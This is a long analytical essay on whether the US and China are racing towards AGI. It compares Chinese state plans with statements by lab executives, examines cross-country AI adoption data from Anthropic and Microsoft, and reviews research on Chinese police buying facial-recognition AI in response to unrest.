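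Chinese companies are drawn towards machines because the country already makes electric vehicles, smartphones, batteries and sensors in huge numbers, and robots need many of the same parts. American companies such as Waymo and Physical Intelligence are among the leaders in driverless cars and robot software, but Chan thinks American robotics companies may struggle to match Chinese production.

The Chinese government also uses financial incentives to influence companies' choices, as Charles Sun of Yale describes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert comments. The finance ministry has proposed that officials treat domestic products as 20% cheaper when they compare bids for government contracts. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu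 adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon because it could hardly win large public contracts otherwise. Sun thinks the state makes it profitable for companies to serve its aims but does not tell them which models to build.

All this makes it unsurprising that a Chinese laboratory works on cheap models while an American one builds a giant data centre. But it doesn't show what the Chinese laboratory would do if it had the same money and chips.

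### What Beijing has asked for

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its "AI Plus" plan, which requires every province and ministry to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The plan sets a target "penetration rate" for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

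These targets are for the use of AI, not for how capable the models must become. They cover smart devices as well as AI agents, so China could make progress towards them partly by selling new phones and cars. The plan describes applications in great detail, such as crop breeding, care for the elderly, medical diagnosis and government paperwork, but does not mention AGI. It is evidence of what the government wanted, not of how far the plan has changed the use of AI in China.

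*Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a companion plan for manufacturing translated by CSET, similarly calls for three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing and 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" for others to learn from. An American laboratory chief would measure progress differently, because this target counts the models that factories use, regardless of which model is best.

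AI Plus also covers frontier work. The State Council wants new model architectures, breakthroughs in AI chips and faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and it encourages researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories". A government interested only in applying existing models would have little need for some of this.

The Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which the legislature approved in March 2026, raises AI's importance further. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. AI Plus has its own section. The government promises only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which is cautious compared with what American companies are already building. But it also commits, in a sentence about model research, to "actively exploring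 pathways towards general AI".

### Does "general AI" mean AGI?

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the five-year plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That claim is too strong if it refers to the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which appeared once in the 2017 national AI plan, in a passage about mathematical models and theories.

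Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, translates the phrase as "general-purpose" AI. In her comment for DigiChina, she argues that it concerns how many uses a system has, while American definitions of AGI concern how closely a system's intelligence resembles a person's. She also notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not use the phrase. To her, this suggests that Beijing regards general AI as a worthwhile long-term pursuit but not an urgent one.

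Chan reads the phrase in much the same way. He cites a 2023 article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which contrasts general AI with "specialized" AI that can do only particular tasks. But the same article says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise and draw inferences as people do, which is close to the American meaning. The phrase is also in the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. So the Chinese phrase can mean AGI, and the translation alone does not show what the planners meant.

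American official language is no clearer, because the US government now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. China's five-year plan gives a few words to exploring general AI but a chapter and a boxed list of programmes to applications, and this difference in space is more useful evidence than the plan's terminology.

### The evidence that China wants AGI too

The leaders of several Chinese laboratories say much more clearly that they are pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview, "Our destination is AGI." Zhipu's chief executive says the company began as an attempt to find out what AGI ultimately is, and Moonshot's founder says he chose the name because he wanted a "moonshot" mission to reach it. MiniMax's founder says his company hopes to reach AGI by working with several kinds of data. Chan, who collected these statements, is puzzled that Chinese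 officials seem so much less interested in AGI.

The most detailed statement came from Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, in a September 2025 speech that Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, presented in full. Wu called AGI inevitable and described it as a beginning, because AI would go on to become a superintelligence that could improve itself. He expects this to happen in three stages: AI learns from what people have written, then acts in the world by using tools and writing software, and finally learns from raw data about the world and improves its own training and design. Wu said Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan over three years with this future in mind. This is the roughly $53 billion that Chan contrasts with American spending on AGI.

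Executives have reasons to say such things whether or not they believe them. In an introduction to Afra Wang's article, the host of ChinaTalk wrote that Wu seemed sincere, but that Alibaba's rising share price probably better explained the change in his message. Investors had been rewarding companies that promised a great deal from AI. Wang describes a "faith gap" in China, where people constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. American executives need investors too, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss Wu's speech as marketing while treating similar speeches in California as proof of a race.

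The state supports some of this work, and the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) gives many examples. The Beijing institute opened in 2020 with backing from the city and two national ministries. In 2023 the city government promised to explore new paths to general AI, including systems modelled on the brain, and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China must seize the initiative and "win the advantage" in AI.

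The article is much more convincing about cities and provinces than about the central leadership. It treats Xi's remarks as a tacit endorsement of AGI, although he did not mention it. AI Plus does not mention AGI either, but the article describes the policy's targets for devices and agents as a form of "applied AGI". Almost any ambitious AI policy would fit that definition. Even the local evidence is mixed, because Chan finds that local documents often use "general AI" and "AI" almost interchangeably and promise the same support for data, computing and applications.

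The Jamestown Foundation article makes a better argument that a government can want both AGI and applications. Widespread use of AI brings the party growth and legitimacy now, and frontier research might bring it a powerful technology later. In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, Helen Toner of CSET similarly says it is "wrong" that China is focusing solely on applications, because some researchers and some parts of the government have long been interested in AGI and superintelligence. She adds that this interest is mainly found at smaller start-ups such as DeepSeek.

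Chan's own work does not support the simple contrast either. *Full Stack*, a RAND Corporation report by Chan, Smith and colleagues, concluded that China wanted to be the global leader in AI by 2030, though its policymakers were not focused on winning a race to AGI. The five-year plan refers to gaining "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Beijing therefore accepts that it is in a competition and wants to lead, but it differs from many American executives about the goal.

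### Choice or shortage?

Chinese companies may concentrate on efficiency and applications because they prefer to, or because they cannot get enough chips to do what American companies do. Both explanations predict much the same behaviour, but only the first would mean that China has chosen another goal and is not in a race to AGI. If the reason is a lack of chips, China may be in the race but progressing slowly.

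A shortage of computing power explains the laboratories' behaviour well. Chan says they work so hard on efficiency "largely out of necessity". Releasing models openly may also be a response to scarcity, since a company that lacks the computing power to serve millions of customers loses less by letting them run its model themselves. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the same pressure in the five-year plan. Under the plan, the government wants to pool computing power nationally and stop local officials from building unneeded data centres.

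The chip shortage explains the government's priorities less well, because they came first. AI Plus resembles "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to spread the internet through industry and public services, and Washington imposed its broad controls on advanced AI chips only in October 2022. China's limits on H200 imports also suggest that Beijing is willing to give up some progress on models to build a domestic chip industry. But a government that wanted AGI eventually, and feared that Washington might cut off supplies again, would protect its chipmakers too.

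Chinese experts also give a reason for not hurrying that is unrelated to chips. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a meeting on AGI at Tsinghua University that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes improve on it, as with electric vehicles. Anyone who believes this can want AGI as much as an American does and still be content to let someone else pay for the initial research. The two countries would then share a goal but disagree about how much they would gain by reaching it first.

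A larger supply of chips would help show whether Chinese laboratories have different aims from American ones or are held back by a shortage. Huawei alone is expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. If Chinese laboratories use the added supply to train much larger models in pursuit of AGI, the shortage was holding them back. If most of the new chips go to running existing models in factories, phones and offices, the difference in aims is real.

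### Could Beijing be racing in secret?

Published plans are good evidence of what Beijing wants its officials to do. A provincial official who reads AI Plus learns that he should get AI into hospitals and factories, and has no reason to think that anyone will judge him on progress towards AGI. The plans are much weaker evidence of what Xi privately expects from AI, and a secret programme would not appear in them. A brief mention of general AI also proves little, because five-year plans mention many things.

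Chan therefore looks at Beijing's actions. He argues that a government sprinting towards AGI would have imported as many H200 chips as it could, taken over private data centres to concentrate their computing power, and discouraged companies from giving away their best models. Beijing has done none of this. He also points out that it allows executives to talk openly about AGI, which would be odd if it wanted to hide the subject.

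The import limits are useful evidence, but the other two signs would not show that the United States is racing either. Washington has not taken over Microsoft's or Google's data centres, and the White House encourages open-weight models. Chan's test can help detect a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project, but it could easily miss a race that private companies run with their own money.

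Official attitudes can also change faster than five-year plans. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's R1 seems to have surprised China's leaders and made them more confident. They invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI. These steps show how much one successful model can affect policy, though they don't amount to a decision to pursue AGI. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing already sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, including the internet.

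### A race between companies

Much of the contrast between an American goal of AGI and a Chinese goal of applications comes from comparing American companies with the Chinese government. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate on whether China is racing to AGI, considers policymakers, laboratories and investors separately. Separating these groups in both countries makes the two look more alike.

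| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National government | Dominance in AI, through the best models, exports and wider adoption | Leadership in AI by 2030, mainly through adoption, robots and domestic chips, with general AI as something to explore |
| Leading laboratories | AGI or superintelligence, often within a few years | AGI or superintelligence at DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, usually without a near date |

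Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the two governments' plans. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models. They differ most over the role of the state, since Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles and Beijing wants to direct resources. The two countries' laboratories differ most on timing. In early 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "a near-term thing", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected something equivalent within one or two years. Chinese executives rarely give such dates.

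In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on China, concluded that the race to AGI is "being run between U.S. companies". They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and thought most influential policy advisers in China were unconvinced that AGI was imminent. They described the Trump administration as more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor and more interested in keeping American technology dominant worldwide. On this account, neither government had made AGI its main goal.

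The companies have their own reasons to hurry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the belief that self-improving AI would turn even a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. It cites a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That claim applies to American rivals such as OpenAI and Google too, so a company that believes it would have to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

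Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go too far if they mean that only American companies are in this race. Liang, Wu and the other Chinese founders say they are pursuing the same goal, and their laboratories are close enough behind the leaders to matter. A more accurate description is a race among perhaps a dozen companies, most of them American and several Chinese, with very unequal resources.

This makes it harder to treat countries as the competitors. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, the leading company changes but America's position does not. We also can't infer from either government's strategy how fast companies are advancing. American companies can move quickly towards AGI while Washington is concerned with exports, and DeepSeek can pursue AGI while Beijing tracks the number of smart devices.

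The winner's nationality would still matter, because governments have power over the companies in their territory. The US government already decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. The Chinese government has shown that it can discipline a technology company. After Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised Chinese regulation in 2020, the stock market listing of Ant, the financial company associated with him, collapsed, and Alibaba kept a low profile for years. If either government decided that AGI was worth having first, it could take charge of the race its companies had started on their own.

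## How differently do countries use AI in their economies?

A country's laboratories can race towards AGI while its offices and hospitals hardly use AI. If national conditions matter as much as critics of the race framing think, we would expect people in different countries to use the same AI in different amounts and for different purposes. The closest available test of this comes from data on a single product that people use in more than a hundred countries.

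### One product in many countries

Anthropic began publishing country figures for its Claude models in September 2025. Anthropic's *Economic Index* compares each country's share of all Claude use with its share of the working-age population:

usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population.

Anthropic scored countries on how much they use Claude relative to their working-age population, with 1 meaning that use is proportional to population. Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as Nigeria.

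For its January 2026 report, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025, located them by IP address, and had Claude sort them by purpose and difficulty. The country figures cover people who use Claude directly, on free or paid plans, but not companies that build it into their own software.

GDP per person predicted a country's Claude use well. Across countries, 1% higher GDP per person went with 0.7% higher Claude use per person, so a country with ten times the GDP per person of another would typically use Claude about five times as much per person. Anthropic finds this unsurprising because the countries that use Claude most generally have good internet connections and many knowledge workers.

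Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, split 114 countries from the same data into three equal groups by income and found that the link between income and AI use was much weaker in the middle group. A doubling of income was associated with about 69% more Claude use among the poorest countries, but only 36% more among middle-income countries such as Brazil and Malaysia.

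Strauss concludes that middle-income countries are adopting AI "beyond what their wealth would predict" and need not wait to get richer. The weaker link between income and AI use in these countries is not enough alone to support the first claim, because it shows only that income explains less of the differences among them. He suggests that education, English and good infrastructure may explain more, but his estimates compare AI use only with income.

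The link between income and AI use only weakly supports the argument from national conditions, because if income were the only condition that mattered, countries would be at different points on the same path. Exceptions to that link are better evidence for critics of the race framing. Strauss finds that people in Israel use Claude about three times as much as expected from the country's income, while people in the wealthy Gulf states use it less than expected.

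Anthropic also compared American states and found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use between them. The link with income is less clear. Between August and November 2025, use grew relatively faster in the states that had used Claude least. If that continued, all states would reach the same level in two to five years. Over the same three months, Anthropic found no sign that low-use countries were catching up with high-use countries or falling further behind.

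So the same product spread evenly within one country but not between countries, as we would expect if the argument from national conditions is right. American states share a language, a currency and most of their laws, and their incomes differ far less than those of Singapore and Nigeria. Three months is a short time, however, and Anthropic says its data cannot rule out much slower convergence among the states.

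### What people use it for

Work is the most common use of Claude. Coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, and personal matters make up a larger share in richer ones. Indonesia had the highest share of coursework.

Microsoft's figures for mid-2026 show a similar pattern. According to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), people in the "global North", roughly the rich countries, mostly use AI to look for information and recommendations, while learning and acquiring new skills stand out in the "global South". Two companies with different products and methods have found much the same pattern, so it is probably real.

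Anthropic's preferred explanation is an adoption curve, in which the first people to use AI in a poor country are mainly programmers and students with specific reasons to use it, and everyone else joins later for more casual purposes. If this is right, Indonesian use will come to look like Canadian use as more Indonesians take up AI.

Anthropic also mentions explanations unrelated to when a country adopts AI. A student can do coursework on a free plan, whereas a software engineer may need a paid one, and people with spare time and a constant internet connection can use AI for nonessential things. If these explanations are right, countries will keep using AI differently for as long as their wages and living conditions differ. Researchers could test this by following poor countries as more of their people start using Claude. If the share of coursework falls while incomes stay low, the adoption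 curve is the better explanation.

Some countries use AI in similar ways. Anthropic found that Australians use Claude much as people in other English-speaking countries do, including in how difficult their tasks are and how much they let Claude decide.

The same AI seems to produce different results in different countries. Anthropic had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's request and Claude's answer. Across 117 countries, the average for requests and the average for answers had a correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect. Anthropic infers that countries with better-educated people may gain more from AI even if they use it no more than others do.

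The correlation does not show that the same person would get more from Claude by writing in a more educated way, because the subject of the conversation could produce much of it. A question about tax law calls for difficult words in both the question and the answer, whoever asks it. If writing in a more educated way did improve the answers, a well-educated population would get better answers from the same model, which would strongly support the argument from national conditions.

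### Counting users of every product

Data on one product can be misleading where people prefer a rival's. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used any generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft starts with anonymous records of activity on Windows devices, then adjusts for other kinds of device, internet access and population. It can observe more than 1 billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

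| Country | Working-age people who used AI, early 2026 (Microsoft) | Claude usage index, 2025 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 63.4% | 4.6 |
| Canada | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| India | 17.6% | 0.27 |
| Indonesia | 14.1% | 0.36 |
| Nigeria | 10.1% | 0.2 |

Singapore's figure is less than four times India's on Microsoft's measure but 17 times on Anthropic's. One likely reason is that Microsoft counts someone who asks a single question the same as someone who works with AI all day, while Anthropic measures the amount of use. Another is that Indians may prefer other products to Anthropic's. Counting users alone probably understates how much countries differ in their use of AI.

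Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) lists further limits. The figures leave out AI features inside other software, such as office programs and business systems. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft gives countries with too little data a regional average, which is presumably why Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and nine other West African countries all have exactly 10.1%. The figure is therefore weak evidence about AI use in Nigeria in particular.

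Estimates of AI use depend heavily on what is counted, even within one country. Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026) gives three figures for Brazil. Microsoft estimates that 19.1% of working-age Brazilians used AI in early 2026, while a Brazilian overview of official data found that 17.5% of firms and 32% of internet users did so in 2025. All three may be correct because they cover different groups. Exame's headline describes Microsoft's world figure as the share of people using AI "at work", but Microsoft counts any use.

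Despite these limits, Microsoft's country ranking supports the critics' claim that leading in AI models and leading in AI use are separate things. American companies make most of the leading models. But the share of working-age Americans using AI reached 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026 and still ranked only 21st, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). France, Spain and Britain had all passed 40% by early 2026.

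Microsoft's figures show no sign yet that AI is overcoming, by itself, the poor national conditions that limit its use. If it were, use should be growing fastest in poorer countries. Between the first half of 2025 and mid-2026, use rose from 22.9% to 28.8% of working-age people in the global North and from 13.1% to 16.2% in the global South. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the South neither caught up nor fell behind in relative terms.

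Language is an exception, because better models have partly removed that obstacle in some Asian countries. The share of people using AI in South Korea rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026. Microsoft says ChatGPT use surged there after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Japan's share rose from 16.7% to 22.5% over the same period. On a common test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese. GPT-4o cut the gap to nine points, and GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test.

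Microsoft infers the effect of language mainly from timing, and new national policies took effect in Japan during the same period. But if Microsoft is right, an American company's better model raised use in South Korea. That would mean the quality of models matters more than some critics acknowledge, and that South Koreans could benefit from a model without their country building it first.

### Does China use AI more than the United States?

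Many commentators believe that the United States is ahead in making AI and China is ahead in using it. Asia Times writes that "America is building AI; China is deploying it." In October 2026 Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, told a conference that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy.

A November 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian, rejects this view and argues that the United States has a decisive advantage. Anthropic's data do not include China, so they cannot settle the dispute.

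Rudd's evidence includes the Chinese government's ambitious AI programmes, especially AI Plus and its targets for smart devices and agents. Supporters of his view can also point to the Chinese public's enthusiasm for AI. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. It also says that China makes "better joined-up efforts" to use AI throughout its economy.

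Plans and enthusiasm make adoption more likely, but neither shows how much AI Chinese firms use. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people who claim China has advantages in AI often mistake ambitions for achievements and treat individual examples as typical of the whole country.

The *Foreign Affairs* article gives a good example of this mistake. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the international press reported that its model was spreading rapidly through Chinese state enterprises, hospitals and local governments. Some months later, analysts found that much of the adoption was slow and superficial. Many institutions had bought a self-contained machine with the model preinstalled and had not connected it to their own software.

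Small hospitals had particular trouble because they lacked information systems to collect the data the model needed. Many, especially in the countryside, still kept patients' records on paper, and electronic records elsewhere were often incomplete or followed different standards. By contrast, 95% of American doctors use electronic records, which makes it easier for American hospitals to use AI to suggest treatments, predict risks and simplify billing.

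This is some of the clearest evidence for the argument from national conditions. Any hospital could download DeepSeek's model, but one with paper records could not make much use of it, and a lead in AI research would not have given it digital records.

The article's other evidence is mostly about things that help firms to adopt AI:

- American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, meaning computing power and software that they rent over the internet.
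- The American market for business software is about ten times the size of the Chinese one.
- Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers written jointly by university and company authors.
- In 2023 and 2024, 150 American universities had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, compared with 38 in China.

Some of this evidence is old. Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, made several of the same points and dated the comparison of cloud use to 2018. The comparisons of cloud use and joint papers both predate ChatGPT, and Chinese companies may have changed a great deal since then. The count of universities is more recent, but a university can train good engineers without publishing at a leading conference.

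Ding gives two reasons for the slow spread of cloud computing in China. Internet censorship and rules on keeping data inside the country made it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services. Large state enterprises hesitated to keep their data on another company's machines for security reasons. If these political and legal obstacles remain, they will slow Chinese firms' adoption of AI, however good Chinese models become.

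The article also argues that central planning slows adoption. For example, AI Plus makes "global cooperation" a priority, so local officials might move money there from areas where AI has already proved useful, such as health care. This is speculative, since officials are also supposed to promote medical uses under AI Plus. A stronger argument is that state support can keep inefficient products on the market, and other firms have little reason to buy them.

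Surveys and estimates of actual use should count for more than either side's indirect evidence, but they are hard to compare. Microsoft's figures put the United States ahead. CSIS also cites a March 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which found almost no difference between North America and Greater China, a region that usually includes Hong Kong and Taiwan. The US Census Bureau found that 22% of American businesses used AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. The Chinese technology company Baidu claims a far higher figure for China, and OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* cites this as evidence that Chinese companies are ahead of their government's timetable.

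| Source | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, early 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | People aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at all |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | Survey respondents who use AI |
| US Census Bureau, July 2026 | 22% | – | Firms that use AI |
| Baidu | – | 81% | Firms with AI agents in core production or management work |

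The difference between 22% and 81% does not measure a gap between the two countries. Baidu sells AI and has an interest in a high figure. Its claim is hard to believe if it covers all Chinese firms, since those include millions of small shops and workshops. The Census Bureau's survey counts firms, most of which are small, so the small share that use AI could still employ a large share of workers.

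Only McKinsey's results in the table come from asking people in both places the same questions. A larger share of respondents in Greater China regularly used AI only for work (25% against 15% in North America), while a larger share in North America used it for both work and private purposes (42% against 31%). These add up to 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America, so people in the two places seem to have used AI for work at about the same rate. However, the survey is more than a year old, and if Microsoft's much lower estimates are roughly correct, its respondents were clearly not typical of the population.

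The ranking also depends on whether one counts AI users or their share of the population. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's figures for 2025 that about 150 million working-age Chinese people used AI, compared with 58 million Americans. The total matters to a company looking for customers, but the share is a better guide to how much AI might raise a country's output per person.

Microsoft may also be undercounting Chinese users. Its estimate for China rose by only 0.1 percentage points in early 2026, while nearly every other country's rose by much more. But the daily volume of text processed by ByteDance's Doubao models nearly tripled between the end of 2025 and June 2026, according to OhmyNews. A few heavy users could account for some of that growth, but it does not suggest that adoption in China has stopped.

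Microsoft's figures also exclude AI in factory machines and robots, where China is concentrating much of its effort, and AI inside business software, where American firms probably have the advantage. It is therefore unclear which country the omissions favour.

The evidence does not support Rudd's claim that China is many steps ahead. Americans are probably more likely than Chinese people to use chatbots and similar tools, but the *Foreign Affairs* article does not show a decisive American advantage across the economy. A better comparison would require surveying firms in both countries with the same questions about the same kinds of AI, including the AI in their machines.

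Most of this dispute is about which country is closer to the same goal. Rudd and the *Foreign Affairs* article both assume that China and the United States want AI throughout their economies and that more is better. Only evidence about why a particular use of AI fails, such as the paper records in Chinese hospitals, supports the argument from national conditions.

### Are other countries losing?

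Most countries have no company that makes frontier models. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warn in *The AI Divide* that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. A country can fall behind in making AI, using it, or being able to choose its suppliers, and a single position in a race cannot show all three.

The United Arab Emirates leads the world in AI use. Microsoft put the country's share of users at 70.1% in early 2026, and Infobae reports 73.3% for the following quarter. Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* attributes this lead to early government commitment, pragmatic regulation and steady investment in infrastructure and skills. Its headline wrongly describes the 70% as workplace usage, since Microsoft's figure also includes private use.

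Comparison with other Gulf states strengthens the case for policy. All are fairly rich, but early in 2026 the share of users was 41.8% in Qatar, 29.4% in Saudi Arabia and 21.1% in Kuwait. Wealth alone cannot explain such large differences, which are good evidence that national conditions matter. They do not prove that policy is the main reason, since these countries' populations and industries also differ. Strauss also finds that Gulf states use little Claude for their income, so a country's position can change with the product measured.

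Ireland, an EU member, ranked third globally for AI adoption in mid-2026 with 49.9%, well ahead of the United States. Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* cites a separate survey by Microsoft's Irish branch, which found that 63% of Irish workers use AI tools at work but only 40% say they have had enough training or guidance. Microsoft Ireland's general manager therefore wants the country to focus on turning adoption into lasting benefits. Neither Ireland nor the Emirates is losing a race to adopt AI, though both depend heavily on models from other countries.

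India is harder to classify. Its share of users, 17.6%, is slightly higher than China's and a little over half of America's, but its population is so large that it has more than twice as many users as the United States. It is also among the five countries with the most total Claude use. Because India has many languages, it is likely to gain from the kind of improvement that helped South Korea and Japan.

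Poorer countries face some obstacles to AI use that better models will not remove. Only about two-thirds of people in the global South have internet access, compared with 90% in the North, and Microsoft puts digital skills at 48% in the South and 70% in the North. AI use in India grew by about 24% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, more than the world average but much less than South Korea's 43%.

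Many African developers have another aim, to avoid depending on suppliers they cannot afford or control. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, finds that they choose models for practical reasons: affordability, access and agency (some control over the technology). Open-weight models appeal on all three counts because a developer can run one without paying its maker and can keep using it if relations with the maker's government get worse.

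Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes growing momentum for DeepSeek across Africa and a race between the United States and China to promote their models. Munga also thinks Washington is missing a second race, over diffusion, while it concentrates on the frontier. This is a real contest between suppliers, but African developers are customers, who gain if it brings them cheaper and better models, whichever country wins.

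American companies also use Chinese models. OhmyNews reports that since February 2026, Chinese models have handled more than 30% of American companies' AI usage each week, measured by volume of text, on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. American models still earn more money, and OpenRouter's customers may be unusually sensitive to price. Even so, a company in the leading country may find that a cheaper foreign model suits it better.

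Rebecca Patterson has written a book chapter on which countries will benefit most from AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' August 2026 podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, she says it is premature to assume that the United States will benefit most, and that trying to predict the winner would be "a fool's errand".

"Losing the race" fits some countries better than others. If Singapore's use of AI doubled, Nigeria could still connect more people to the internet and benefit from doing so. An Indian company that answers customers' calls for American firms is closer to being in a race. If those firms can replace its staff with AI before it has found other work to sell, it will lose customers as a direct result of their progress.

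## Do governments use the same AI differently in policing and war?

The figures on AI use in offices and factories don't cover police forces and armies, where a government's political aims ought to matter most. Shops in Chengdu and Chicago both want to save on wages, but the two cities' police may want to use the same camera for quite different purposes. Chengdu's police serve a party that treats unrest as a threat to its rule, while Chicago's answer to elected officials and courts. If critics of the race framing are right about national conditions, the differences between countries should be especially clear in policing and war.

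### Facial recognition in China

Rulers who cannot be voted out still have to worry about protests. Facial recognition software helps the police identify protesters, track them afterwards and deter others from joining. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the need to control unrest creates demand for AI in China, whether the AI then reduces unrest, and whether police contracts help the firms that win them.

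The researchers combined three sets of records. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news, and nearly 3 million government contracts from the finance ministry. In about 28,000 of those contracts, the police and other security agencies bought from AI firms. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The researchers also collected the software registrations of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms.

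They first compared each prefecture (the level of government below a province) with itself over time. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), its security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

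Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the spending. To address this, the researchers used local weather conditions such as thunder, which help predict whether unrest elsewhere in China also breaks out in a particular prefecture that day. Officials can't control the weather, so the unrest it explains provides a cleaner test. The effect was larger on this test, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 100 random starting points, the median estimate was lower, at 0.24, but still above the original one.

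They also used the weather to test whether the technology works. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI than average, the effect of weather that usually favours unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect was less than half its usual size. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks. The police also reorganised around the technology, like the factories that rearranged their machines for electricity. After buying AI, they hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

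The estimate of a quarter is less certain than the finding about purchases because, in the simplest version of the analysis, it only narrowly passes a lenient statistical test. The data also include only reported unrest, so better censorship might look like better policing. However, the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is a less likely explanation.

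The contracts also helped the firms. Within two years of its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers such as shops. The firms were also three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts with other public bodies in the same places had a smaller effect, and firms without contracts did not seem to lose out. Beraja and colleagues think one reason is that a firm working for the police may get access to street-camera footage, which it can also use to train algorithms for other customers.

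These counts of registered products are a poor measure of quality, and the program that sorted the products by customer was right only 72% of the time. Still, the study adds to the argument from national conditions, which is usually about how countries use existing technology. In this case, a government's political aims also affected what its firms invented.

The researchers do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. They also point out that democracies can have a similar cycle, since American military research produced the internet. Their data end before the current generation of language models, which firms do not train on footage from police cameras.

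### Who buys surveillance AI?

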